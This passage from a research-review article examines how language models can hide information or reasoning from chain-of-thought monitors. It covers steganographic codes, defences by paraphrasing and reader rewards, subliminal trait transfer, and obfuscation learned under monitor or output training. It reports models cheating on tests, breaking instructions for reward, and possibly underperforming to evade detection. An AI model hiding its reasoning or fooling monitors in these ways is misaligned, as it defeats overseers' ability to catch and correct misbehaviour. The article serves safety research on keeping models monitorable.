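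The measure also gave the right result when anyone could read the code. A model trained to summarise loan applications was penalised for naming the applicant's nationality, which determined the decision. The style of its summaries still revealed the decision, but the original model, without this training, could predict the decision from them equally well, at about 88%, so there was no positive gap. In an earlier version of this experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, much longer training eventually produced a code that the original model could not read, so a gap of zero early in training does not rule out a positive gap later.

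### What it missed

In one test on maths-heavy problems, the cipher changed the words but left the digits alone. Most of the text was unreadable to a person, but the normalised gap never rose above 0.15 because the outside reader could still work out the answer from the numbers. The gap rose sharply when Anwar and colleagues asked whether the reasoning mentioned being tested, which depends on the words. A reward based on whether the outside reader gets the answer right would also miss unreadable words when the numbers are enough to work out the answer.

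Timing is another problem, because a report might contain half of a message that the driver can use only after learning something else next week. A test today would find no gap, because the driver can't use the information yet either. Anwar and colleagues prove that this can happen and that any finite list of questions will miss some hidden information. A longer list still helps, because information escapes it only if it is irrelevant to every question. A model that recognises the test could also do badly on purpose, which would shrink the gap.

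### Paraphrasing

The main alternative to a reader reward is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the text before it reaches the intended reader. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, recommend using a trusted model that is weaker than the writer, so that it can't notice the hidden information and carry it over. With a chain of thought, the paraphraser has to replace each part before the writer continues. If it paraphrased only the copy that goes to the overseer, the writer would still be using the original.

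To test the defence, Roger and Greenblatt hid random bits in a model's answers, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them, and tried to recover the bits. They also checked whether paraphrasing made the answers worse. Under the right conditions, at most 3 bits per kilobyte survived on average. This is very little, but a 10-kilobyte chain of thought could still carry 30 bits, enough to distinguish about a billion messages.

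Paraphrasing removes spare capacity. Suppose a paraphraser picks each of the ten free wordings in the warehouse report by flipping a coin. The driver then can't learn anything about the inspector's wording choices from the report, so all ten spare bits are lost. If the paraphraser instead swaps each wording only one time in ten, about 5.3 bits remain. A reader reward leaves all ten bits available, because every version earns the same score and the driver still receives the inspector's own wording.

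However, the rewriting has to be applied to every text. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested it on 104 messages hidden in word choices. Rewriting every text prevented full recovery of 103 of them. Rewriting only the texts flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms prevented full recovery of only one. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but led to changes in 35 of 104 texts with no hidden message.

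### When the meaning carries the message

A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, so it also keeps anything hidden in the meaning. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, used four models and two sets of problems to compare messages hidden in the pattern of a model's reasoning with messages hidden in particular words. After ordinary paraphrasing, the messages in the reasoning pattern survived more often in all eight comparisons, by 35.8 percentage points in one of them.

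Paraphrasing that targeted the specific pattern lowered the share of messages recovered in full by 58 to 72 percentage points compared with ordinary paraphrasing. But a developer would first have to know or guess the pattern.

A reader reward wouldn't solve this problem. The altered chains mostly led to the same final answers, so a reader scored on those answers would be unlikely to mark them down. A fixed outside reader could still help with detection, since Zhou and May found that a different model could decode the messages when it was told what to look for.

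Anwar and colleagues report similar limits. They hid a fact in loan summaries in six ways, and the steganographic gap was positive for all six, at 27 to 52 points. They then tried two paraphrasers. The gentler one completely removed only one of the six signals. The more aggressive one disrupted all four signals that didn't depend on meaning, but it damaged relevant content in 12% to 24% of the summaries. In one case, it turned annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the figure. The two signals that depended on meaning survived both paraphrasers almost intact.

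These results also cast doubt on a test that Anthropic has used to look for hidden reasoning. The company paraphrases a model's correct chains, trains one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and compares the two. If both do equally well, the chains may have contained nothing hidden, or the hidden information may have survived the paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning. But Anwar and colleagues planted their signals deliberately, and signals that arise in ordinary training may be easier to remove.

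Paraphrasing and a reader reward can also work together. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser to shrink the gap on one of their private vocabularies, and penalised it if the writer's own answer changed. The gap almost disappeared because the paraphraser made the information readable to the outside reader instead of destroying it. A paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward shrank the gap much less.

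This is close to a fixed-reader reward, except that the reward went to the paraphraser instead of the writer. The writer wasn't trained during the experiment, so it could not learn a code that the paraphraser would miss. The outside reader also came from the same base model as the writer.

### Hiding a message and hiding a computation

If the inspector already knows that no supervisor is around, it only has to hide one fact. But to hide a ten-step plan while working it out, the inspector would have to record each intermediate result in the wording of a sensible report about pallets, read it back, and use it to find the next one.

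Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel reported in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (September 2026) that models learn to hide a known message far more easily than a working computation. When models were trained on worked examples, learning to hide a computation took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as learning to hide a message, and some models never learned it. The exception was a visible task with many repetitive, arbitrary choices, on which models learned to hide computations under every training method tried. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is in combining the parts of the task, because models did each part well separately.

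This is fairly reassuring for the self-reading arrangement, where a writer needs the harder skill to conceal a long piece of reasoning. It is less reassuring for the partner arrangement, where one model may only need to pass a single fact to another. A message can earn the reader reward and still have ample capacity to hide that fact.

Hidden computation, the harder skill, may also become less necessary. Models that failed at it often got the first few steps right, and Schulz and colleagues think the models worked these out silently and then hid the results, which takes only hidden messaging. A model that can do more steps silently needs less hidden computation, because it can hide the results instead. The study also tested the strongest models only by prompting them. In one training experiment that rewarded only the final answer on the convenient task, a large model learned to hide its computation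 but a smaller one did not.

### Subliminal learning

Text can also pass on traits that nobody meant to hide in it. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, student models picked up a teacher model's favourite animal from its number sequences. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported this effect, called subliminal learning. In their experiments, traits largely failed to transfer unless the teacher and student shared a base model.

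Tang and colleagues summarise the original explanation. If two models start with the same weights, training one on the other's output tends to move it towards the other in general, whatever the output is about. A differently built model doesn't share that starting point.

Most later work on different base models has found weak transfer or none:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. No student's preference rose by more than 1.3 percentage points, and most fell.
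- *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, using a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the teacher's base model improved by 16.8 points. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.
- Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found some transfer between base models, but it was weak.

Having a different base model from the teacher gives a student less protection when it learns from more than the teacher's numbers. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. A preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of them, it passed more strongly than from a teacher with the same base model as the student.

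Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another, even after filtering. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work suggesting that the meaning of such prose keeps faint traces of the preference, which people and other models can often spot. If so, the student models are learning from something an outsider could also read.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and usually when they changed the student's standing instructions between training and testing. Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. They tuned the learning rate for each size of add-on and found that smaller add-ons transferred more. With the smallest,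 a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were trained on the same data. Training all the weights also transferred the preference when they used much more data. A developer who updates a reader with a small add-on, hoping to change it as little as possible, could therefore make it more likely to pick up the writer's habits.

For the fixed-reader remedy, this is better evidence for freezing the reader than for using a different base model. Even a copy of the writer can't pick up traits this way if it isn't trained. A different base model matters more when the developer updates the reader or trains it alongside the writer.

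Subliminal learning also doesn't show whether one model can decode another's hidden messages, since nobody asked the student models to decode anything. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 readers is more direct evidence, but its result has more than one explanation.

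## What this means for monitoring chains of thought

Developers want readable chains of thought mainly so they can catch misbehaviour. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action or investigate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect monitoring to work.

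The stronger reason is that models need to write things down to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves up through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through a token the model writes, so a calculation with more steps than the layers can perform has to pass through the text. The weaker reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

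OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI also calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough.

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose this opportunity in several ways. Longer reinforcement learning may make the language drift. Developers may train the chain directly, for example to make it shorter or more presentable, or change it indirectly by training the outputs. New architectures may let models do long calculations without writing anything. A reader reward could reduce the drift, but it doesn't address new architectures, and it is itself a way of training the chain directly.

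### Useful text and innocent-looking text

Many researchers advise against rewarding or penalising what a chain of thought contains. The main evidence comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues summarise the result as showing that such training can teach a model to keep misbehaving in ways that are harder to see.

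Suppose the warehouse inspector writes, "I'll report a leak so that this pallet gets moved." If a monitor penalises that sentence, the inspector can avoid the penalty by not inventing leaks or by not writing that it is inventing them. If it only stops writing about the lie, it can keep whatever it gains from lying.

A reader reward can have the opposite effect. If a frozen reader has to predict from the chain whether the inspector will report a leak, the incriminating sentence helps, and removing it lowers the reward. But a reward for useful text can turn into a penalty for text that looks bad:

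- The reader may refuse to work with suspicious text. Many commercial models have been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a reader that stops at "let's hack the tests" gives the writer a reason to leave that out.
- The developer may score the reader against the answer they want instead of what the writer does. If the inspector earns reward whenever the reader concludes that it is honest, the reader is just a monitor to be fooled.
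- False starts and doubts may distract the reader. RLTR rewards text that helps a reader solve the problem, which could favour a tidy explanation over a record of how the writer got there.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites a study by Kaufmann and colleagues in which chains became obfuscated when the reward for the chain conflicted with the reward for the output. A reader reward is therefore safest when being open doesn't lower the writer's total reward. If the developer also penalises every cheat that the reader detects, being open about cheating does lower it.

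Rewarding monitor accuracy directly doesn't guarantee much improvement. Anwar and colleagues report that this approach produced only limited and inconsistent gains in earlier work by MacDermott and colleagues, and they suggest that a right-or-wrong score gives the model writing the chain of thought little guidance about how to change it.

### Leaving the chain alone is not enough

Avoiding all rewards on the chain doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training only on outputs can hide misbehaviour. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking chains too. And because the output depends on the chain, a safe-looking chain may make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a mitigation for each problem, and the two mitigations together improved the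 balance between monitorability and task performance.

A flawed output reward can teach a model to break its instructions even without a monitor. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the prompt asked for correct code, but training rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. The models broke their instructions in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the right reward.

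The monitor flagged only 18% of the violations. A model could write three times the permitted number of words after a chain of thought that was mostly about staying within the limit. To fix this, Yan and Hewitt had a language model guess from past attempts what the reward favoured, and added that guess to the prompt during training. The chains then included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Two measures of monitorability rose by 24 and 42 points on average.

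A KL penalty may make things worse. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model with a KL penalty cheated while its chain of thought indicated otherwise, and the model without one cheated openly. Two runs are weak evidence, but a plausible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discourages the trained model from admitting it.

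Developers have also trained on chains of thought by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened to several released models, with no clear loss of monitorability, although subtler effects are possible. OpenAI still aims to avoid it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis and notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three models.

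But Redwood Research points out that a general monitorability score could stay the same even if a model stopped revealing something rare. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one chain in a thousand, and the grader penalized only those chains. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without its score changing. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the chains scored only 1.5% of attempts. A reader reward would normally apply to every attempt, so these incidents are weak evidence that such a reward would be harmless.

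### Handing the answer to another model

The writer also reads its own reasoning and is still being trained, so it can learn a private shorthand even if the outside reader is frozen. A more thorough remedy is to have a different, frozen model read the reasoning and then answer or act. RLTR does something similar to calculate the reward, but the writer still gives the answers after training. Here the frozen model would do this after training too, so the writer would always depend on a reader that can't learn its shorthand.

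The main benefit is that the writer can influence the action only through text that a monitor can also read. To get a pallet moved, the inspector has to write something that the frozen forklift driver already responds to. The inspector could still lie about a leak or exploit one of the driver's quirks, but the lie would be in the text, where an overseer could check it against camera footage.

This design might also have exposed the violations in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, though nobody seems to have tested this. A frozen model that read a chain about staying within the word limit would probably have written a short answer, which earned nothing under the flawed reward. To earn the reward, the writer would have had to put "exceed the limit" in its chain.

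The obvious drawback is lower accuracy. If the writer's reasoning is sound 80% of the time and the reader uses sound reasoning correctly 90% of the time, the pair will be right on about 72% of problems, plus a few lucky guesses. This loss may grow as the writer improves and the reader doesn't. A better reader would help, but the developer would have to check that the writer's text still worked with it. Running two models also takes more memory and time, although reading is faster than writing because a model can process a whole passage at once. The delay would matter most for agents that take hundreds of actions in a row.

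The design also provides little protection if the reader can copy the answer, as most readers in Cheng and colleagues' study did when they had to answer immediately. The developer would have to remove the answer, as Yu and colleagues did, or hand over to the reader before the answer appears.

A single handover at the end also can't stop the writer from using private notes along the way. In a chain of 10,000 tokens, the writer can leave itself a note near the start and use it near the end. Switching models every 500 tokens doesn't solve this if the writer later sees its own earlier passages. A stricter version would have the frozen model restate each passage in its own words and show the writer only the restatement. This combines the handover with the paraphrasing that Roger and Greenblatt tested, but each restatement would take more compute and could introduce errors. It might be worth it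 for a few high-risk tasks, but probably not for everyday use.

### Readable text may not show what mattered

Even if training makes every sentence in the chain clear, an overseer may still be unable to tell which sentences affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems.

They took 30 problems from each of six test sets and had small Qwen models write ten solutions to each. At every step of a solution, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

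importance = chance of reaching the same answer with the step − chance without committing to it

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential.

Two steps can look alike but differ greatly in importance. In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. That step changed nothing. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

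Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text. Because 50 continuations give only a rough estimate, even a perfect judge would disagree with some of the labels. The researchers estimated the best achievable score by using half of the continuations to predict the labels produced by the other half. The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of that score on a measure that combines precision and recall.

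Training the judges on other solutions helped, but mainly when the solution was wrong. The table shows how many of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were in fact consequential:

| Solution's final answer | Trained judges | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

Even the success on wrong solutions may be partly superficial, because the consequential step is often the one where the model states its final answer.

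These results matter less for monitoring than they might seem to, because a monitor usually has to notice that a model plans to cheat and doesn't have to rank every step by importance. The measure can also give a necessary step a score of zero. For example, if a model always works out the same subtotal, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer, even though the model needs the subtotal to finish.

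Du and colleagues found that turning on a model's thinking mode raised the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards from 24% to 61%. This shows that the model could reliably solve these problems, but because every continuation included fresh reasoning, it doesn't show that the model could have skipped the working. Their conclusion that the model had effectively solved the problems before it began to write therefore goes too far.

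In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the position paper, Korbak argues that researchers overstate the problem of unfaithful reasoning because they often test tasks that don't require a chain of thought. Du and colleagues' results partly fit this, since solutions to the harder problems nearly always had at least one consequential step.

A reader reward encourages the writer to include steps that help the reader, which may not be the steps the writer itself relied on. Anwar and colleagues' reward for informative chains more directly targets the link between the chain and the output. They applied a version of Du and colleagues' measure to a model whose chains they had shortened. The share of chains with at least one consequential passage rose from 37% to at most 42%, which is within the margin of error.

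Another approach is to leave the model less room to reason silently. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues trained a small model to skip its remaining layers when the next token was easy to predict. With a moderate setting, the model skipped about 6% of its layers on average, and its coherence, as rated by another model, fell from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. With the most aggressive setting, it skipped 22%, and the rating fell to 1.1. They had not yet finished the second stage of training, which rewards skipping more layers, or tested whether more of the reasoning moved into the text. If more of it does, that would support Korbak and colleagues' stronger reason for monitoring, which a reader reward does not affect.

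### Does readability cost performance?

The best-known example of a trade-off between readability and performance, which Sullivan and Koller cite, is the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). To stop it mixing languages in its chain of thought, the DeepSeek team rewarded it for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced its performance.

Neither this result nor RLTR's gain in accuracy is a good test of Sullivan and Koller's theorem that any cap on drift also caps the reward, though the first seems to support it and the second seems to contradict it. The theorem is about the best score any model could achieve under a cap, and real training runs stop well short of that. RLTR's writer improved compared with ordinary training on the same problems for the same number of steps. A reader reward can make training more efficient at that stage and still limit the score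 the model can eventually reach.

DeepSeek's reward also measures something different from usefulness to a reader. It penalises a Chinese word in an English chain even if every reader understands it. A frozen model that knows both languages can understand text that mixes them, so a reader reward might avoid the drop in performance DeepSeek found. But it would also allow mixed text that an English-speaking overseer couldn't follow. Developers who want people to be able to read the chains may have to train for that separately and accept some drop in performance.

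The effect of reader rewards on accuracy varied across experiments. Accuracy rose slightly with RLTR's related readers, stayed about the same with Yu and colleagues' verifier, and fell by about three points for Sivakumaran and colleagues' Qwen writer. None of these runs approached the scale of commercial training. The clearer drawback may be longer chains. In one of Anwar and colleagues' tests on science questions, their reward lengthened the average chain from 71 sentences to between 81 and 115, depending on how far they let the model's behaviour change.

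Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in how the model behaves. The same reasoning applies to performance, but competing companies have an incentive to give up very little performance to keep their models monitorable.

### Messages that aren't text

All of this assumes that models communicate in words. But in latent communication, one model passes its internal vectors (long lists of numbers) directly to another. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 main methods published by mid-July 2026. Some send the vectors from one layer, while others send the results a model stores to avoid processing the same text again.

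Supporters of these methods say they are faster and can carry more information. The sender doesn't have to write a message token by token, and the receiver doesn't have to process it from the beginning. Liu puts the capacity of a token at about 15 bits and that of a single internal vector at more than 40,000. But the second figure is the space needed to store the vector's numbers, and the receiver may be able to use only a small part of it.

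*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest savings. In its system, Interlat, one model plans a task and another carries it out. Compressing the planner's message to as few as eight vectors made communication up to 24 times faster, while performance stayed competitive.

Uncompressed messages improved accuracy much less. The table compares Interlat with a model trained on complete written plans, and with Interlat when the researchers replaced its message with random vectors that had similar overall statistics. The household tasks take place in a text-based simulation, and all scores are percentages.

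| Test | Interlat | Written plans | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar settings | 70.5 | 67.1 | 65.7 |
| Household tasks, new settings | 65.4 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Competition maths | 36.9 | 38.4 | – |

So in new settings, the content of the vectors made almost no difference for this Qwen model, which has 7 billion weights. The content helped a Llama model more.

Interlat also shows that freezing the reader does not guarantee messages that people can understand. It first trained the receiver to use vectors, then froze it while training the sender to write shorter messages that the receiver could still use. A frozen reader keeps the sender to a format the reader can already use, and here that format was vectors, which are meaningless to people.

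For now, these methods work mainly when one developer has access to the internals of both models, so agents from different companies still need text. Liu describes a hybrid in which models exchange vectors with each other and use natural language wherever people need to oversee the work. But the planning often happens in the messages between models, so an overseer who sees only the final text may miss the most important part.

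Something similar can happen inside a single model if it reasons in vectors before writing a token, which researchers call "neuralese". Press reports in September 2026 suggested that Astra's architecture moves in this direction. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought this might be the worst development for AI safety so far if the reports were accurate. A reader reward does not directly affect this kind of reasoning. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders may help, but they have the problems that Šekrst and Geld describe.

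### Which readers to train with, and which to keep back

A developer who still wants to use a reader reward has to choose the readers and the question they are asked. Frozen readers from several model families are the best starting point. They should be strong enough to follow clear reasoning but too weak to solve most of the problems alone, which also makes them cheaper to run. The developer should check that the readers don't refuse to process descriptions of misbehaviour.

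For monitoring, the readers should predict what the writer will do, including when the writer is wrong or cheating, rather than only find the right answer. The developer should hide the final answer from the readers and subtract from their score what they could have predicted without the chain of thought, as Hase and Potts's baseline allows.

Developers should keep at least one model family out of training to serve as a held-out reader. Suppose the training readers' accuracy rises from 60% to 75% while the held-out reader's rises from 60% to 62%. Most of the improvement is specific to the training readers, and the developer should stop training or change the readers. People also need to read a sample, because models from several families can understand compressed text that people can't. As an easy additional check, any capable model can rate legibility and coverage using the prompt from *A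 Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons et al., 2025).

Developers should not rely only on average scores. To address Redwood Research's concern about rare admissions, a developer could train a copy of the writer to misbehave occasionally and mention it in its chain of thought, then apply the reader reward and count how many mentions remain.

The monitor that watches the finished model should not be one of the training readers, because it would keep making the mistakes the writer learned to exploit. For instance, Lazaridou and colleagues' fixed listener would have scored the multi-task speaker as improved, even though people found it harder to understand. Anwar and colleagues leave monitors out of their reward partly for this reason, so the writer has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

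Ideally, the monitor would also come from a different model family than the training readers, because related models tend to share mistakes. It makes sense to save the strongest available model for monitoring and use weaker ones as training readers.

Even a monitor that never contributes to the reward can become less reliable over time. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one the monitor rates best, the choice favours versions whose problems the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues warn of a similar "evolutionary pressure" when developers use a monitor to find and fix problems across many training runs. Choosing among ten versions exerts far weaker pressure than training against the monitor for thousands of steps, but the effect accumulates over the years. A developer can limit it by using one held-out reader for routine comparisons and keeping another for the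 final check before release.
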